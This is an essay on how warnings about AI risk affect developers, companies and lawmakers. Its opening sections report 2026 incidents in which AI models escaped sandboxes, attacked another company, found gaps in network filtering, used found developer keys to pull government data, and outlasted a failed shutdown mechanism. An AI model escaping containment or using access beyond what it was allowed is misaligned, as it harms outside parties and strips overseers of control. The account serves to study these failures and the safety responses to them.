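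Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they were aligned.

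OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other systems. Before the attack, it had mainly monitored the uses it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system checks the internal activity of OpenAI's more capable models at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

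About a month later, on 20 September, another model escaped. During a training task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case (its structured argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the shutdown mechanism also failed. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

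By then OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. Agents had also reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. All the information was already public. The evaluation group Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

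OpenAI later said the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But Condon reported that the decision to halt came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The 20 September date seems to refer to the one run that OpenAI stopped first. If so, the wider pause lasted less than a week.

More changes followed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. By November, according to EconoTimes, the company was training research models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before staff could use a research model, and again before public release. It could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, and output would also stop if the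 halting system went down. It had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These are real changes in how OpenAI works, made within four months. They also show that a company can briefly stop some capability work while its rivals carry on, contrary to the simplest version of the argument from competition. Lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, but nobody forced OpenAI to, and President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

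The incidents also give a first result for the test of whether better sandboxes make escapes rarer. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. That counts against the idea that the first escape was due only to a badly built sandbox that engineers could quickly fix. But one repeat isn't enough to show a trend. The September escape also did far less harm, and a company that monitors more of its models will notice more escapes.

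### Whether earlier arguments prepared the response

OpenAI had written down part of its response beforehand, which is a reason to doubt that events moved the company where years of argument had not. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release the model. This rule makes sense only to someone who thinks a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, which is an old point in the safety literature.

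The rule appears to have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow down. On 7 August, the company concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It gave this and the Hugging Face attack as its two reasons for slowing down. Outsiders had also used the rule to put pressure on the company. Wildeford told Fortune in July that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

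OpenAI's request for more evidence of alignment also suggests that earlier safety work influenced it. Any company whose software had broken into another firm would fix its security and consult its lawyers. It would have less reason to postpone its largest training run until it knew more about how its models behave, unless people there already believed that a model might pursue the wrong goals. Worried staff may have contributed to the decision, since several hundred employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" three weeks before the August announcement, although OpenAI didn't mention them.

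But the preparation was patchy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were theoretical, and that OpenAI was already rewriting it in August. The company's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework. People had warned for years that a system might get around its restrictions, yet OpenAI didn't monitor every model that used tools until one had attacked another company.

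The most likely explanation is that safety arguments supplied the thresholds, methods and people that OpenAI drew on in August, while the incidents made it willing to accept the cost and delay. If so, outreach that seems to achieve nothing for years may still affect what a company does after an accident. This is hard to test because it would require comparing OpenAI with a company that had similar accidents but had never paid attention to the arguments.

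Anthropic, which has long engaged with safety arguments, provides a different kind of rough comparison. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into systems during testing. According to Axios, it argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Both companies knew the arguments and had incidents in the same month, but they responded differently. Anthropic may have had milder incidents or better safeguards, or it may have been less willing to stop.

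### The limits of one company's account

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is for safety or for some other reason. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, found people raising this problem online in August. Some suspected marketing, and others wondered whether AI companies would start to cite safety when a training run was going badly.

OpenAI's finances don't settle whether it was serious. Its revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic. A delay then was expensive, which suggests that OpenAI was serious. But a company that is behind also has more need of a respectable explanation for late models. OpenAI said the security work had caused great cost and delays, but gave no amounts. Sam Altman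 said he still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

The pauses are also weak evidence of what individual developers believe. A few executives can stop a training run, and the people working on it will stop whether they are frightened, annoyed or indifferent. If many of OpenAI's developers had changed their minds, some would probably have asked to move to safety work afterwards, and the company could publish how many did.

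Three weeks after training resumed, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped from test environments. If the case goes far enough, it may reveal internal messages from July and August, which would be better evidence of why the company paused than its public statements.

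## How safety arguments can draw people into capability work

Safety arguments helped bring OpenAI into existence, although its pauses in 2026 suggest that they can also help slow capability work. Several leading AI companies began with people who set out to build advanced AI because they took seriously the warning that it could be catastrophic.

### From warning to building

Suppose a talented programmer hears the basic safety argument and believes most of it. She might then reason like this:

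1. AI far more capable than people is possible.
2. It could arrive within her working life.
3. Nothing else she could work on matters as much.
4. Nobody can stop it, because someone will always be willing to build it.
5. The outcome depends on who builds it first, and she trusts herself and her friends more than the people in the lead.
6. So she should start an AI company, or join one.

She learned from the safety argument that AI is possible, perhaps near, and enormously important. She added that nobody can stop it and that the right people should build it first. A safety advocate might dispute those two additions but can't easily leave out the earlier claims, because few people will worry about a technology they consider impossible, centuries away or unimportant.

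Her faith in the right people also doesn't address the basic argument, which is that a system whose goals nobody knows how to set is dangerous whoever owns it. Good owners help only if they act differently, for example by spending longer on alignment or stopping when a test goes badly.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ego, fear and money* that all three were connected to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making him DeepMind's first major investor.

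The introductions began when Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, according to *Book Review*, the newsletter Millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Yudkowsky's institute owned the Summit brand until 2012, according to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. So people who feared AGI provided both the event and the introduction that helped DeepMind get funding.

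Saying that safety arguments caused DeepMind's founding is a much stronger claim. They may have shaped Hassabis's plan, but he had wanted to build AI since his teens, and in the late 1990s he started a computer games company partly to use early AI in its games. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same biography, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI.

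Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is a clearer example. Around 2012, Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk hadn't thought of this danger, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He apparently believed a one-sentence safety argument and responded by funding capability work.

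### The emails that led to OpenAI

Sam Altman reasoned much like the imaginary programmer in an email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and is collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*. On 25 May 2015 he wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and having a board of five decide how to use the technology in unclear cases, and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

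These emails show what Altman told a possible backer, which may not be his whole reason for wanting to build AI. Musk was already worried about AI, so this pitch was likely to appeal to him. The trial didn't settle the founders' motives either, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said afterwards that power was driving them, not love of humanity, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). The two motives are hard to separate, since anyone who fears the wrong person will control AGI has a reason to want control of it.

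Musk gives a different origin for the company. He testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). This fits poorly with the date Metz and colleagues give for the quarrel, Musk's birthday party in July 2015, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by then. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013, which would fit better. On either date, in Musk's version too, an argument about whether AI would destroy humanity led to a new AI company.

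The founders also heard an early objection. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the court documents, warned Musk that promising to share AI openly could increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the warning within minutes, and Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but defended sharing for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. The founders paid attention and accepted part of the objection, but Sutskever's answer didn't address whether starting a second AGI project was dangerous in itself.

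Seven weeks later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world. He had helped start OpenAI because he feared what AI might do, and his fear of DeepMind now gave him a reason to hurry.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

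The claim about DeepMind is well supported. Altman was in a good position to know about OpenAI, but he gave no details, and his May 2015 email doesn't mention Yudkowsky. He may also have been teasing a critic, since Yudkowsky had been publicly blaming AI developers for humanity's likely end. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought similar ideas to a much wider audience, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the book partly motivated OpenAI's founding.

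It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else," because the researchers who made neural networks work surely did more. But even if his influence was much smaller, it was the opposite of what he wanted, since he has written that OpenAI's launch trashed humanity's chances of survival.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had doubted the Singularity Institute's framework in 2011, led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Metz and colleagues report that he thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, according to five people familiar with the matter, and left when this failed. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls. Jaan Tallinn, who had compared AI risk to a bomb during the 2011 call with Amodei, was an early investor.

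The founders' concern about safety is well documented, but it can't be what first drew them into capability work. Amodei was already building one of the world's most capable language models before the group founded a rival company. Concern about safety better explains why they founded it and why people like Tallinn supported it.

The belief that competitors would be less responsible also helps explain why people stay. Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, similarly said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible"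 competitors.

DeepMind's founders thought that understanding the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's didn't trust OpenAI. Only one company can be the most careful at any time, so most people who start or join an AI company because they think it will be the most careful must be wrong. Daniel Filan of METR, quoted in Transformer, compared this to finding that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

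### The case for cautious builders

Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in fearing AI and building it. He wanted to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits. The argument for building AI despite fearing it is better than Filan's comparison suggests. If AI is coming whatever any one group does, careful people who refuse to build it will leave the work to people who worry less. By building it, they can test safety methods on the most capable models, delay a dangerous release, pay for safety research, and tell governments from experience what the systems can do. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to use more powerful models to work out how to make later ones safe, which requires having such models. And if a group's refusal would delay AI by only a few months, the group may be giving up a lot of influence for that short delay.

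Critics reply that every new company makes the others hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. Three careless companies are racing. If a careful fourth joins with an equal chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition adds four points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 21.5%. The careful company reduces the risk only if its entry adds less than 2.5 points.

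The release of ChatGPT may be a real case of this. *Book review* says that OpenAI released it hastily because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic had one but hadn't released it. If this account is right, Anthropic was as cautious as its founders had promised, yet it still sped up the race by existing. Mallaby visited Hassabis as ChatGPT was taking off and asked how he felt. Hassabis answered, "this is war", as Mallaby recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

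A careful company may also become less careful as it competes. Anthropic weakened one of its central safety commitments as competition grew, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". Her criticism is harsher than the change alone justifies, since a company can loosen one rule and still be safer than its rivals. But if founders justify their company by saying it is more careful, it has to stay that way until the most dangerous systems arrive.

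### Whether the companies would have appeared anyway

If other people would have started similar companies at about the same time, safety arguments did little to speed up the race. DeepMind looks hard to replace. Mallaby says Hassabis gave up half the company for about $2 million because nobody else would invest, and that there was "no plan B". But Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help.

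Big companies soon saw that neural networks were valuable without needing a safety argument. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who stopped the auction at $44 million. The field would probably still have attracted money without DeepMind, though perhaps later and with fewer people openly aiming at AGI.

Without safety arguments, ordinary business motives would have been less likely to produce OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Musk suggested announcing $1 billion in funding and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful project, and OpenAI's founding ended that hope. DeepMind's founders had insisted on a safety board as a safeguard. In Mallaby's telling, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of the board in August 2015, listened to the company's plans,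 then used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis and help a competitor.

Mallaby leans towards thinking an AI race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and argues that Altman and Musk seem to have started it for reasons unrelated to competition with China. According to the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Hassabis once believed that a single company could take responsibility for safety, but now thinks only governments can solve the problem.

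Anthropic would probably have raised money without investors who cared about safety. Tallinn has argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising it, though he accepts that investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

Safety arguments probably changed who leads the field and brought some companies into it earlier than commercial motives alone would have. Nobody knows how many years earlier, but even two or three could matter a great deal if alignment research depends more on time than on better models.

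### Capability jobs as a first step

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when people who came to AI through safety groups or effective altruism take ordinary capability jobs. They often say that they will learn skills and move to safety later, or that whoever took the job instead would care less about safety. One member of the movement complained of constantly meeting capability researchers and AI salespeople at its gatherings, who mostly shrugged when asked about the ethics. There seems to be no count of how many people take this route or how many later move to safety work.

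People who join AI companies don't always do capability work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, for Anthropic, planning to help design the character of its model Claude. But a better-behaved Claude presumably also sells better, and the revenue pays for more capable models.

### When saving the world is the absorbing goal

For Musk, and perhaps for Altman, a safety argument inspired the goal of building AI rather than competing with it, as the absorption view assumes. If they shut anything out, it was the option of not building, not the warning. We would expect this from the goal-shielding experiments, because for someone who builds AI to save the world, stopping is a rival way to serve the same purpose. The emails are only weak evidence for this, though, because Altman said he had thought a lot about whether anyone could stop AI, so he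 may have seriously considered the idea before rejecting it.

This kind of absorption could be harder to interrupt than curiosity. *Book review* quotes an exchange in which Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A researcher who continues for that reason knows it is a poor one, and Hinton did eventually change course. But someone who builds AI to prevent a catastrophe has a moral reason to continue, and frightening news can make the work seem more urgent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He already believes AI is dangerous, so to change his mind about working there, someone would have to show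 him that Anthropic makes the danger worse.

Before joining, one early Anthropic employee prepared for that possibility by writing a list of sufficient reasons to quit. In the same list, the employee ruled out pay and pledged donations as reasons to stay.

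## Whom to address, with what message and what request

Warnings about AI have led some listeners into safety research and others into AI companies, so campaigners have to think about whom they address and what they ask for. The four views of developers imply different choices.

If developers are absorbed in capability work, timing matters more than wording. Campaigners should approach them during breaks in that work, such as after a conference deadline, between jobs, or while a company has paused training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. They should also approach people who haven't committed to a line of work yet, such as students choosing a doctoral topic. They could also prepare material for the weeks after the next accident, when developers will already be asking what went wrong.

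If developers have weighed the arguments and rejected them, another introductory essay will waste their time. A campaigner should ask which premise a developer doubts, bring evidence about it, and be prepared to lose the argument. Asking first also avoids offending them. In an online discussion of how to talk to a team about to launch a very powerful system, one reader said it was condescending of the writer to call the team's safety plan amateur, because the team would know the system best. The writer replied that someone can be great at building AI and not so great at making it safe. Both points are fair, so a campaigner should find out what the team has already tried.

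If the problem is poor presentation, campaigners should change the speaker and the material, much as Hobbhahn and Bowman did. If competition constrains developers, persuading them one at a time achieves little, and campaigners should either ask them to act together or appeal to governments, which can make rules for every company.

Students may be the easiest people to reach before they commit, but they have no say in what AI companies do. They are also the easiest to draw into capability work, a risk that doesn't arise with engineers who already train frontier models. A speaker who warns students should therefore also offer a specific safety project or job opening.

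### Rules and motives

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, described two ways of getting developers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. Extrinsic measures are rules and incentives that push developers towards such designs even if they don't want them, while intrinsic measures make developers want them. Baum thought that earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

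His intrinsic measures include social norms, respected messengers, appealing framing and stigma. In an AI company, the norm might be for every project to include a test for dangerous behavior. A respected researcher could introduce the test and present it as good engineering, and a team that skipped it might be embarrassed to say so.

Baum also argued that whether a rule works can depend on how people react to it. Dog owners generally obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, though officials rarely enforce them. But Baum notes that people sometimes believe a ban on burning the US flag might lead to more flag burning, because burning one would become a protest against the ban. This example illustrates how a rule might backfire, but it doesn't prove that one has.

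A company is unlikely to train a dangerous model in protest against a rule, but the rule could still reduce the cooperation regulators depend on. According to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, a bill introduced in 2026 would send violators to prison for up to 20 years. A developer who would welcome a negotiated slowdown might fight a law that seems to treat her as a criminal, and staff who feel accused may tell inspectors less.

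The dog law works partly because neighbors can see offenders and obeying takes little effort. Training runs happen out of sight and can be worth a great deal, so good norms can't replace inspection, but they can make it cheaper. In the earlier example of two companies, each always gained 20 by racing. If inspectors catch 20% of offenders, the fine has to be more than 100 to deter racing. If reports from employees who support the rule raise that share to 60%, a fine of 34 is enough.

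Stigma is harder to use well, because if it makes conscientious people leave capability work, the people who stay will be those who mind the stigma least.

### Recruiting capability researchers one by one

In 2022 a behavioral scientist proposed on an online forum that the safety movement try to recruit all capability researchers into safety research until someone solves alignment. Safety advocates would talk to researchers individually, learn which approaches worked, and train newcomers to mentor others. They would also try to make safety research more prestigious than capability research. The scientist compared capability work to burning fossil fuels and noted that oil company jobs pay well but carry little prestige.

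The most detailed reply strongly opposed it. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and the field included hundreds of thousands of people if engineers were counted. Talking to them all would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours from people who could be doing safety research. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. The critic also warned that researchers might find an organized effort to convert them strange or even unethical.

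Some academics have reacted that way. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that the suspicion was like what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

A supporter of the plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress in general capabilities. If so, ten hours with each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. That is feasible, but these people have the most money and status to lose, and many have heard the arguments already.

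The critic's best point was that persuading a capability researcher to move to safety does little more good than recruiting an equally talented physicist. If each doubling of research effort produces roughly the same amount of progress, one more researcher matters far more in a small field than in a large one. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. Moving ten people from capability to safety work cuts capability effort by 0.1% and raises safety effort by 10%, so almost all the benefit comes from the safety work they go on to do.

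If only 1,000 people do the capability work that matters, the loss to capability rises to 1%, still much smaller than 10%. But the calculation treats the two kinds of research as separate, and the critic accepted that some work, such as learning from human feedback, contributes to both.

New recruits also need places to train. One participant in the discussion recalled a training course that had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants. When so many willing people can't get a place, persuading another one adds little until somebody pays for more teachers.

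### MIRI turns to governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, gave up on developers as its main audience. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that it had mostly done alignment research and outreach to people who might do technical work, but now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Chuck Schumer asked attendees at a US Senate forum how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

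Web traffic and a senator's question are evidence of attention, but only weak evidence of belief. MIRI's plan, however, doesn't depend on any particular view of developers. If governments can stop frontier development, it matters less whether the people doing it are absorbed, unconvinced or trapped.

In its communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wanted to reach policymakers, their staff, their advisers (especially those with national security experience), and the public. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts, and did not think it had to. It still wanted to talk to very technical people, because they were its most committed advocates and the only audience able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

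MIRI also rejected advice to sound more moderate. It argued that plenty of other groups were already doing that, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a watered-down message won't motivate drastic laws. In its view, policymakers would pass strong enough laws if and only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

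The "only if" is doubtful, because legislators often vote for strict rules on the advice of an expert or party leader they trust, without fully understanding the danger. Bluntness can also backfire. A participant in another discussion argued that a stricter version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. But MIRI, as a campaign group, can say what it thinks is necessary and leave the compromises to others, as long as its tone doesn't discredit the negotiators.

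One MIRI staff member dissented. She expected more from technical research, ideally with experimental evidence, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She also hoped to build a consensus among researchers. Developers remain an important audience under that plan, because officials who hear a frightening claim will probably ask an AI expert whether it is true.

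### ControlAI's briefings

The campaign group ControlAI went directly to lawmakers, beginning in the UK in December 2024. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan, defended it in February 2026 in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. He divides outreach into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. In his experience persuasion is the easiest part, because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else, and most had never heard the case that AI could cause extinction. He argues that most policy groups treat persuasion as the hard part, so they worry about seeming respectable and avoid talking about extinction.

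Reports from the briefings support him on what lawmakers knew. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025) estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. They had few staff, and hardly any of them had time to study AI. Cold emails and relentless, polite follow-up worked better than she had expected. About one in three of the lawmakers she met signed ControlAI's statement.

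The rate later rose to nearly one in two, according to lgonza and a co-author in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026). By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members had done the briefings. The authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare.

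They rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. By their figures, it gained about eight supporters a month, compared with four for Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gained about ten a month and ended in the Climate Change Act, but it had a far larger staff and an issue people already knew about.

The statement that supporters signed is less dramatic than the campaign's descriptions of it. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, but the signatories themselves say only that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A politician could therefore sign it without thinking extinction at all likely.

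Some signed without much persuasion. If the rate of nearly one in two applies to all 160 or so meetings, about 78 people signed after a meeting, and the other 47 signed by email or before their meeting began. This fits Alfour's claim that persuasion is easy, but it fits equally well if people give up very little by signing.

One critic of Alfour's essay counted 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112 supporters at the time, and looked up five at random. Only one, Ben Lake, seemed to have spoken about superintelligence. Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. The reader argued that politicians have to accept the underlying view of the world before they will take real actions. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder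 and more important than the one before.

Later events provide a partial test. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that ControlAI published the letter and that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Support for a ban is much harder to win than support for regulation, so more than 70 signatures compares well with the 93 supporters at Westminster that the milder statement had by May. But signing a letter also takes little commitment, and the signatories still lacked the prime minister's support, which mattered most.

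Lake was due to lead the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). One committed politician may do more than thirty who signed and then forgot about it, a difference that a count of signatures doesn't capture.

ControlAI's approach may not work as well on developers. Lawmakers defer to AI experts, but developers are experts themselves, so being told that famous colleagues are worried won't settle the question for them. About half of Vael Gates's interviewees who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument once someone explained it, which is close to ControlAI's rate. But a developer who agrees may have to reconsider her career, while a lawmaker can sign a statement right away and lose nothing.

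Campaigners can't simply replace developers with lawmakers, because they quote developers to persuade lawmakers. leticiagarcia advises against opening a meeting with "AI poses an extinction risk", since a lawmaker will reasonably ask a policy adviser how she knows. Opening with the 2023 statement signed by scientists and company heads works better. Alfour uses the same statement more than any other evidence, though he complains that it is getting old and its signatories have since become less explicit. Before his debate, Lake cited a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. Without earlier outreach to developers, these campaigners would have had much less to show politicians.

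This also weakens Alfour's complaint that technical safety work distracts people from telling the public about extinction. The critic noticed that Lake's speech on superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

There may still be too few campaigners. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI safety and argues that extra effort would now do more good in advocacy. The ratio alone can't show that, since nobody knows what the right ratio is. The post's remark that repetition convinces people is more useful, and leticiagarcia's experience with follow-up emails supports it, but most outreach to developers has been a single conversation.

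### Why Arkose lost its funding

In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder interested in this kind of field-building and to several smaller ones. The funders who turned it down have not made their reasons public. A reader of its closing announcement thought Arkose had been doing a good job and regretted that outsiders couldn't learn why funders disagreed.

In its earlier appeal for money, Arkose wrote that several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their bar. They may just have been polite, but if they meant it, they probably didn't think the calls were doing harm overall. They may have thought the calls were useful but other projects were better, or they may have wanted stronger evidence than self-reports.

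### Counting gains and losses

A simple model can show what a funder would need to know. Measure everything in years of useful safety research. Let *a* be the share of people who move towards safety because of the outreach, *b* the share it puts off, and *c* the share it draws into capability work. Let *G*, *L* and *K* be the gain or loss from one person of each kind, and let *h* be the hours spent per person. The value of an hour of outreach is then

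(*aG* − *bL* − *cK*) / *h*

The figures in this example are purely illustrative. A group holds 100 conversations, and each takes three hours including preparation and follow-up:

| Result of the conversation | People | Effect of each, in years of safety research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards safety | 4 | +2 | +8 |
| Is put off | 10 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Goes into capability work | 1 | −3 | −3 |

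The group gains 3 years of research for 300 hours of work, or one year for every 100 hours. If the other figures stay the same, it breaks even when two people in every 100 go into capability work, because their 6 years of harm cancel the remaining gain. Above that rate, the group would do better not to do the outreach.

The break-even point depends heavily on what people would have done anyway. If two of the four who moved towards safety would have done so regardless, the real gain is 4 years, the total becomes −1, and the group breaks even at only two harmful recruits in 300. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth for Arkose's calls.

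Better records would not settle this quickly either. Among Arkose's 311 professionals, a harm rate of 1% would produce about three capability recruits and a rate of 2% about six, so a count of four or five would fit either rate. A funder who read every follow-up form might still not know whether the programme was well above the break-even point or at it.

Breaking even is also too low a standard for a funder, because the same hours could go elsewhere. If a training course produces 0.015 years of research per hour, 300 hours of it would produce 4.5 years. The conversations would beat that only if fewer than one person in 200 goes into capability work.

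Rare disasters could outweigh everything in the table. If one conversation in 10,000 led someone to start an AI company, and that company did as much harm as the loss of 1,000 years of safety research, the expected loss would be 10 years for every 100 conversations, more than the whole gain of 8. A survey of a few hundred people would not detect an outcome this rare. The risk depends on who is listening. An ambitious billionaire who hears that AI will decide the future might start the next OpenAI, as Elon Musk's history suggests, but a mid-career engineer is unlikely to.

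The same caution applies to governments. Ministers are unlikely to do capability work themselves, but one who learns that AI could be decisive for national security might fund a national project to build it first. Briefings for officials should therefore cover why nobody can yet control such a system in as much depth as how powerful it would be.

### How much to ask for

Developers can respond to a safety argument by signing a statement, giving some time to a safety problem, changing jobs, or stopping capability work. Each requires more of them than the one before, so fewer will agree to it.

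Signing a statement takes little effort, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the ability to slow down later. A signature helps most when somebody else uses it, as ControlAI did with the 2023 statement. People who draft statements should therefore write a sentence that a politician can quote and a doubter can't easily reinterpret, even if fewer people sign it as a result. They should also plan what to ask signatories next, because people who have signed may feel they have done their part.

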